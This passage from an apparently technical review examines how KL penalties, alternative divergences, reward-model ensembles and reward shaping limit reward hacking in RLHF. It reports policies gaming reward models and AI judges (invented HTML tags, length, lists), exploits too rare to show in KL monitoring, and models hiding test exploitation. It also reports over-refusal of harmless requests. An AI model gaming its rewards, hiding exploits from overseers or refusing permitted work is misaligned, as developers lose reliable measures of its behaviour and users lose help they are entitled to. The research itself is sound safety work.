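The table compares this method to a KL penalty and to no regularisation. The instruction-following results are win rates against reference answers. The mathematics results are accuracy on test questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

| Task and reward | Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
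|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
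| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The mathematics results show how much the penalty's value depends on the reward. Fixed rules gave the policy up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for the right format. The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's final accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This model started at only 3%, so it had to change a lot to improve, and the penalty discouraged that change. The penalty made almost no difference for the larger model.

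The researchers then replaced the rule for correctness with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge. The judge was given the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the KL penalty it reached 55.5%, still well below the 72.9% that the same model reached under fixed rules with no penalty.

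The KL penalty raised the smaller policy's accuracy under the AI judge by only 3.5 percentage points. This gain may be noise, since the standard deviations across three seeds were 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. Gradient regularisation raised accuracy to 41.0%, an improvement much larger than the variation between seeds.

The mathematics experiments do not show how well a KL penalty tuned for these tasks would work, because Ackermann and colleagues fixed β at 0.05, a cautious value from their earlier work. They did not tune the strength of gradient regularisation here either, but they tried two learning rates for it and found that the larger one helped.

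They did search over β for instruction following, and gradient regularisation still did better. They also repeated the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three repeats, by between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. The KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the repeats, so the quality of the starting policy and reward model mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Reference resets did best of all in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

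Gradient regularisation would not steer the policy away from a broad, flat error in the reward, which a reward model may have if it slightly overrates every flattering answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even encourage reward hacking if the reward had flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not see this happen. Their proof also treats responses as continuous, while text consists of discrete tokens. The assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards is weaker in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

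### The heavy-tail objection

A more basic objection is that in some circumstances no KL penalty can work, whatever the value of β. To see why, it helps to start with the best theoretical case for the penalty. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the reward model's average error on the trained policy's responses:

average error ≤ [KL + ln E(exp(λ × error))] / λ

Here λ is any positive number, and E is an average over the reference policy's responses. The reference policy is fixed, so the second term is a constant. If this constant is finite, limiting the KL divergence limits the average error.

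The average of exp(λ × error) is infinite for every λ if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential decay. The inequality then gives no protection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to stop a model from exploiting its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies may earn no more true reward than the reference policy.

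Suppose an exploit adds t points to the proxy reward but nothing to the gold reward, and the trained policy uses it once in every t responses. The exploit then adds 1 point to the average proxy reward, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence depends on how rare the exploit was under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where the exploit's probability under that policy was 1/t³, with a light tail, where it was exp(−t).

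| Points from the exploit | How often the policy uses it | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | Once in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With a light tail, gaining the extra point always requires about 1 nat of KL divergence, whereas with a heavy tail the required divergence falls towards zero as the exploit becomes more extreme. Raising the penalty coefficient β does not help, because the policy can shift to a rarer and more extreme exploit for which the penalty is negligible. A developer monitoring the KL divergence would see almost no change in the model.

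Kwa and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β can make the best policy's true reward as high as we like. The result depends on the independence assumption, which they accept real reward errors probably violate. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the content of the response.

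### How serious is this objection in practice?

Tests so far suggest that at least some reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, which implies light tails. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

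Random samples provide little evidence about very rare exploits, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, so the penalty would easily deter this exploit.

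These tests cover two fairly small reward models from 2024 or earlier. They also measure the distribution of the scores, not of the errors, because the true reward is unknown. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain.

Developers can also rule out the catastrophic case by limiting the reward. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 has no extreme values, and developers can clip a reward model's scores to a fixed range. Neither prevents ordinary reward hacking. The exploit in the first section's three-answer example had a reward of only 3 and still dominated the model's answers at low β.

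Finally, the theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a trillion responses is unlikely to appear in any training batch. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, which could still improve the true reward.

They are more worried about setting a fixed KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Suppose a policy has reached its target and can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. Once the hacks account for most of its reward, making them more extreme raises the score greatly, while making normal answers somewhat worse lowers it only slightly. The policy can therefore let its normal answers get worse and use the KL this frees for more extreme hacks.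 This informal argument suggests that a model can get worse while still meeting its KL target.

### Other measures of drift

One response is to replace KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare responses. The main candidate is chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from 1% to 50%. The KL divergence is 1.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 24. If the exploit instead starts at one in a million, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 250,000. Some papers define the chi-squared divergence as half these values. KL grows with the logarithm of the exploit's original rarity, while chi-squared grows in proportion to the rarity itself.

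With heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence in the earlier table shrank towards zero as the exploit became more extreme. The chi-squared divergences for the same three policies are about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so a chi-squared penalty grows as the exploit becomes more extreme.

Chi-squared divergence also gives a more useful guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's errors under the trained policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times their root-mean-square size under the reference policy. If the root-mean-square size is 0.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average size after training cannot exceed 0.4. The guarantee requires only that the squared errors have a finite average under the reference policy, so it covers some heavy-tailed errors. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this link between chi-squared divergence and reward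 accuracy to design an alternative to DPO for training on a fixed set of preferences.

A chi-squared penalty also discourages rare good behaviour. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it every time, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats but the chi-squared divergence is 999. Unless its coefficient is tiny, the chi-squared penalty would stop the model from learning the solution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the penalty is not too conservative for training on fixed preference data, which contain little information about rare responses anyway. That argument does not apply directly to reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, which can confirm that a rare answer is correct.

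Experiments give chi-squared some support. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several penalties in five environments, including training a language model on human preferences, with five seeds for each. Chi-squared often produced a higher true reward than KL. However, the comparison used the best coefficient for each penalty, which would be hard to find for a developer who cannot measure the true reward.

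In the same experiments, penalties that compared the situations the two policies reached consistently did better than penalties that compared only their actions. A penalty on individual actions can miss small changes that eventually lead to very different situations. In an environment that involved controlling blood glucose, for example, a penalty could compare the glucose levels that resulted from each policy. Changing the comparison does not by itself answer the heavy-tail objection, since Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on the situations reached has the same weakness.

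Another approach is to improve the reward instead of restricting the policy, for example by combining several reward models.

### When the base model already has the flaw

All of these penalties encourage the model to stay close to the reference policy. This is not necessarily safe, because the reference policy may already give wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied what happens to such answers under verifiable rewards.

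If a checker gives every accepted answer a reward of 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). Suppose 40% of the reference policy's answers to a question are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted by the checker, and 55% are rejected. After training to the optimum, the ratio of correct to wrongly accepted answers is still eight to one, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.04, almost every answer passes the check, with 89% correct and 11% wrong, so the exploit is more than twice as frequent as it was before training.

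Real training does not follow this formula exactly, because one network answers every question, so training on one question also affects its answers to others. Training can make a wrong answer less likely everywhere, even on a question where the checker accepts it, if the checker rejects that answer on many other questions. It can also make the answer more likely everywhere if the checker accepts it on most questions.

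Li and colleagues tested this by training a tiny transformer of about 102,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions. Each question had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every answer's exact probability throughout training. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrongly accepted answer, training without a KL penalty reduced this figure to 2.5%. When all the questions had the same wrongly accepted answer, the figure ended at 16% on average, but varied widely across the ten seeds. The difference between the two cases almost disappeared when the researchers trained a separate copy of the network for each question, which supports their explanation.

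They then added a KL penalty to the case where each question had its own wrong answer. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the share of accepted answers that were wrong to its original level of 13% and reduced true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserved mistakes that training would otherwise have removed. Some of the lost accuracy also came from ordinary wrong answers that the checker rejected, because the 13% share alone would have left accuracy at about 87%.

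The penalty should be more useful when training makes the exploit worse. With sampled GRPO and a wrong answer the checker accepted on every question, training without a penalty raised the wrong share by 66 percentage points. Staying close to the base model's 13% would have been much better. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the one training would produce without the penalty.

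The experiment was small and artificial. The researchers deliberately taught the base model the wrong answers, and each exploit was a single two-digit number, whereas a large model could use many versions of the same trick. Whether training suppressed or encouraged an exploit also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest learning rates with the standard optimiser, Adam, training encouraged even the wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one question.

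The experiment also suggests that developers who can repair the checker should focus on wrong answers that it accepts for every question. Li and colleagues trained a model using a checker with both kinds of flaw and compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the answer shared by all the questions led to an accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 90.9% for removing answers specific to each question. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The reward during training stayed above 97% in every case, so developers could not have used it to tell which repair worked better.

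## How is the reward model itself regularised?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Developers can also improve the reward so that moving far does less damage. They can train several reward models and distrust scores on which the models disagree, change how a single model learns from comparisons, reshape its scores before training uses them, or retrain it on the policy's latest answers. Most of these methods have reduced over-optimisation in some experiments, but none reliably eliminates it, and nearly all add a setting to choose.

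### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. Usually the members learn from the same comparisons but start from different seeds, in the hope that an exploit which fools one of them will not fool the rest. The simplest way to combine their scores is to take the mean. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the disagreement:

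combined score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 4.67 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.9 |

With λ = 0, answer A beats answer B by 2.0 to 1.2. With λ = 0.1, A still wins, by 1.53 to 1.19. With λ = 0.5, B wins by 1.17 to −0.33. The winner changes at a λ of about 0.17, and the lowest-score rule also picks B. B is the right choice if model 3's low score for A reflects a real flaw that the other two models' scores don't reflect. But if A is a good but unusual answer that model 3 scored too low, the cautious rules wrongly reject it.

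The comparison also assumes that the three models share a zero point, which ordinary training does not ensure. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a model's scores for that prompt would not change its preferences. A model whose scores happened to be low would then always set the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which centres the pair on zero. The paper gives this penalty a weight of 0.01 but does not explain the value.

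### Do ensembles prevent reward hacking?

The first study of ensembles for this purpose, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), had very encouraging results. It repeated OpenAI's gold-reward experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five much smaller proxy reward models. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels at random because human labellers often disagree.

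With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Under label noise, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but still needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it, which did not notably lower the gold reward. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

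Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and used 0.5 for best-of-n. Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and both did better than ensembles of three. However, the researchers used the final gold reward both to compare these settings and to pick the best KL penalty for each method, which a developer without a gold reward could not do.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a harder test at Google, using preferences from human labellers. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They disagreed much more about the responses of a policy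 trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining seeds.

Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, those picked by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

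Even the ensembles with separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble overrated the same feature.

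Different types of error probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Random label flips do not favour any particular feature, but the human preference data slightly favoured longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. Google's experiment is closer to real development, so its more cautious conclusion is safer to rely on.

Developers who use an ensemble still have to choose β. In Google's experiment, the best β tested on the assistant task was 0.05 for the smallest reward models and 0.01 for the largest, using an ensemble of separately pretrained models and the mean rule.

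### Errors that every model shares

Later work explains why disagreement is a poor way to detect this kind of failure. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates lists by one point, their scores are exactly what they would be if lists deserved the extra point, so no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Disagreement measures only the errors that averaging would partly cancel, and finding the errors that all the models share requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

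Shared errors also limit what extra members can add. If the errors of J equally noisy models have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is only as accurate as the mean of

J / [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

independent models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four real reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors the whole ensemble shares.

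They also used five reward models to choose among a small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. Using the lowest score or a disagreement penalty each gave 10.8%, which is one more problem. The best single model, chosen on separate problems, reached 7.5%. On average, using all five beat using one by 2.8 percentage points, but no rule clearly beat the mean. The test was too small to rule out modest differences between the rules, and it did not involve reinforcement learning.

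Reward models from different developers can share errors too, including ones that matter for safety. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models, built on three families of language model, on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It compared their scores for a wrong answer stated plainly and the same wrong answer expressed with uncertainty. The uncertain version is more honest, but the models scored it higher only 0.7% to 27% of the time. A correction to the models raised this to between 46% and 66%. Without the correction, all five would usually score the falsely confident answer higher, so penalising disagreement in an ensemble of them would do little to discourage false confidence.

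Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Their main practical drawback is the extra compute they need, since every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. Google's results suggest that members sharing a network are likely to make more of the same mistakes, because they have more in common.

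### Changing how one reward model learns

Another approach is to train a single reward model that generalises better to unfamiliar responses. Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts tokens, with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the hidden states, the internal representations of text that the rest of the network has learned.

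Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the token-predicting layer and trained it alongside the new one:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In the version that worked best overall, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Both layers use the same hidden states, so these have to stay useful for both writing and scoring text. The researchers set α to 0.01, or to 0.001 when the scoring layer was linear. They report that the smaller value worked better with the linear layer, but don't say how they compared the two.

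They tested this against two simpler changes to the preference loss. A margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, replaces the usual loss with

−ln σ(score gap − m)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability, and m is a margin that is larger when one response is much better than the other. If the preferred response already leads by 2 points, the ordinary loss is 0.13. With a margin of 1 it is 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Yang and colleagues calculated m from quality scores in their dataset. The other change, label smoothing, treats every preference label as if it had a small chance of being wrong, which they set at 10%.

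The table shows how often each reward model picked the better response on data unlike its training data. The first two columns are for a 2-billion-parameter model on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The last two are for a 7-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

| Method | Helpful, honest, harmless (400,000 training comparisons) | Helpful, honest, harmless (40,000) | RewardBench average (40,000) | RewardBench safety (40,000) |
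|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 73.4% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 74.7% |
| Margin loss | 75.0% | 69.8% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Label smoothing | 72.1% | 68.8% | 72.1% | 67.5% |
| Mean of three models | 76.8% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| Text-generation loss | 79.8% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 83.6% |

The text-generation loss did best in every column of results and needed only one reward model. The margin loss and label smoothing helped on some tests and hurt on others, so neither is a safe default. More data narrowed the gap between training with and without the text-generation loss, at least on safety. With 400,000 comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench's safety questions with that loss and 86.7% without it.

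Yang and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models, using PPO with no KL penalty. With the ordinary reward models, the gold reward began to fall early in training. With the text-generation loss, it rose along with the proxy reward. The gold reward came from another reward model trained on the same family of data, so this test could miss errors that both models had learned.

### Removing length from the score

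Reward models often overrate long answers. To counter this, *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output layers. One learns the part of the score that correlates with length, and the other learns the part that does not. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second layer's score.

The ODIN paper compared its method with simpler remedies, such as clipping the reward or subtracting a penalty for long answers. Getting the best results from these remedies required tuning several training settings together, and the paper found no clear rule for doing so. ODIN gave a better balance between quality and length with both PPO and the ReMax algorithm. The paper did not test ODIN on kinds of reward hacking other than length.

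A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO, using nine versions of the reward. After one pass through the data, the AI judge DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with those of a model that had been fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for length.

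| Change to the reward or reward model | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| L2 penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1,868 |
| Standardise by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Average the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
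| Rescale to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN produced the longest answers, although it is designed to stop the policy from gaining reward through length. This is one result from one set-up, but it suggests that the method does not necessarily work in new set-ups.

### Centring, clipping and squashing

Fu and colleagues' method, which won that comparison, reshapes the score without changing the reward model. It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then applies the sigmoid function to the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the reward model's implied probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference. A difference of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.98, and 10 becomes 0.99995. An exploit that raises the difference from 4 to 10 therefore adds less than 0.02 to the reward.

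Ordinary clipping may have failed because its limits depended on the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. Reward hacking decreased with a fixed ceiling of 5.

The benefit shown in the table is probably larger than a careful developer would see. The table measures each policy after a full pass through the data, long after the unmodified run had collapsed, and a developer who saved earlier copies could have kept a better one. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the unmodified reward, but the table does not include that run. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because large rewards mainly harm PPO's value function, which GRPO does not have. These results may therefore matter less for the many recent recipes that use GRPO or a variant.

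Squashing the reward also changes how strong a given β is. In the first section's three-answer example, the exploit had a reward of 3 and the good answer a reward of 1. If the reference answer scores 0, the sigmoid turns these into 0.95 and 0.73, which shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.22. The same β is then nine times as strong relative to that gap, so a developer who adds the sigmoid should choose β again.

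### Retraining the reward model in rounds

All the methods so far use a fixed set of preferences, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. Developers can instead collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. The new preferences give the reward model examples of the policy's most recent exploits. They also supply the kind of outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab show an ensemble lacks.

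Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers, and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran nearly every version with eight seeds.

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

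Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable approach. A policy continued from the previous round could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

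They also tested whether the reward models from earlier rounds were worth keeping. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights from all rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the lowest score did substantially better and came close to the result from pooling all the preferences.

The simulation favoured retraining in one respect, because the same gold model supplied the labels and later judged the policy. Human labellers may miss an exploit in every round. If they prefer summaries that copy the source, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, their new labels will teach the new reward model the same preference.

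### Do these methods leave fewer settings to tune?

Most of these methods add settings. A disagreement penalty needs a value for λ and a number of members, the text-generation loss needs α, and a margin loss needs a way to calculate m. Repeated rounds add the most choices. Wolf and colleagues considered three ways to combine the preferences, four ways to combine the reward models and three starting points for the policy, which makes 36 possible recipes, not counting the choice of how many rounds to run. The lowest-score rule has no λ, and rescaling to between 0 and 1 has no coefficient, but both still require a choice of β.

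Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a way to remove λ. They imagine an adversary who can make the low scores in an ensemble count for more but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The worst average score the adversary can achieve, including this penalty, is

−β × ln[average of exp(−score/β)]

This approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β). A developer who has already chosen β would then not need to choose λ separately.

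At the values of β that developers use, though, this rule gives extreme results. With β = 0.05, λ is 10, and answer A from the three-model example gets a combined score of about −45, even though none of the models scored it below −1. The exact formula gives −0.95, which is almost the same as the lowest score. Coste and colleagues recommend a β of 0.01, for which the rule would give a λ of 50, but they used a λ of only 0.1 in one set of PPO runs.

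Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version is too pessimistic when β is small, but they still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. However, the variance is also hard to estimate, and with five members the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance, even if the scores are normally distributed. The rule also requires the ensemble's disagreement to match its real uncertainty. The ordinary preference loss does not encourage this, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

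There is no strong reason for one number to control both how far the policy may drift and how much to distrust the reward. Hahami and colleagues say the two can differ, and suggest multiplying β by a constant when calculating the disagreement penalty. The developer would then have to choose that constant instead of λ.

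## How do these settings affect misbehaviour outside the training reward?

A setting can change behaviour that the reward does not measure, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, or whether its written reasoning matches what it does. In experiments so far, raising the KL coefficient β stopped bad behaviour from spreading beyond a narrow training task, but it also weakened safety training and made models less open about exploiting faulty tests. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models, often with only one to three runs per setting.

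### Refusals and harmful answers

When the reward favours safe behaviour, a strong KL penalty can hold back the change developers want. In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Their reward needs no safety labels and is higher when the model is more certain of each next token. Models that have already had some safety training tend to be more certain when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer, so rewarding certainty mostly rewards refusals.

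The researchers tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests, using 20 jailbreak techniques. The table shows the results for four values of β.

| β | Attacks resisted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 6.4% |

These figures appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted 84.3% of attacks before the training. More attacks succeeded with every increase in β, and doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 nearly quadrupled the number.

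The model resisted the most attacks at the lowest β, but it also lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one. It scored best on both benchmarks at β = 0.005. A developer who chose β by attack resistance alone would therefore have ended up with a less capable model. Shen and colleagues recommend values between 0.0005 and 0.005, and used 0.001 for their main results.

Counting resisted attacks also doesn't penalise over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps because going further made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. They don't give a false-refusal rate for each β, so it is unclear how much of the improvement at low β comes from better judgement and how much from a general reluctance to answer.

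In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used false refusals to set the KL penalty. They trained LLaMA-7B using PPO, with a reward model trained on both ordinary instructions and safety comparisons. The penalty was the only PPO setting they tuned. They kept the KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level.

The resulting model wrongly refused at most about 5% of the time across three test sets. It gave unsafe answers to between 0.4% and 18% of harmful requests, compared with 17% to 91% for the model before PPO.

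This is a rare published case of developers choosing a KL limit by measuring an unwanted behaviour, but Janiak and colleagues describe the threshold in one sentence and do not show how quickly refusals rose. A limit of 6 may not suit another model or reward. That limit is well below the 27 nats at which the gold reward peaked in Wang and colleagues' PPO runs, so a limit chosen for average quality could allow many more false refusals.

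### When narrow training causes broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer's data may look harmless or cover only a narrow topic.

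Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defence. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward, so they added the penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = prediction loss + β × KL

The KL term measures how far the trained model diverges from the original, safe model on the training examples. These values of β can't be compared with those used in reinforcement learning, because here β multiplies a term in a different kind of objective.

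The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They asked each model general questions, and an AI judge identified coherent but misaligned answers. They also asked each model about its training topic to check whether it had learned the behaviour in the data. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

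| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

At β = 0.1, the value the researchers chose, the penalty removed about 91% of the broad misalignment, but also almost half of the behaviour in the training data. That behaviour was harmful here, but the penalty could weaken a useful new skill in the same way. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers report both 2.2% and 3.0% for the legal data at β = 0.1, so small differences in the table mean little.

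The penalty blocked harmless learning in one task, which changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three altered versions, but with the penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

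A small reinforcement-learning experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and averaged the results over three seeds. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with no penalty, 88% at β = 0.1 and 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different defence, which mixes a small amount of safe data into the customer's data. They selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Adding 5% of such data cut the 7-billion-parameter model's broad misalignment by 94% and left its behaviour on the training topic intact. However, about 13% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty.

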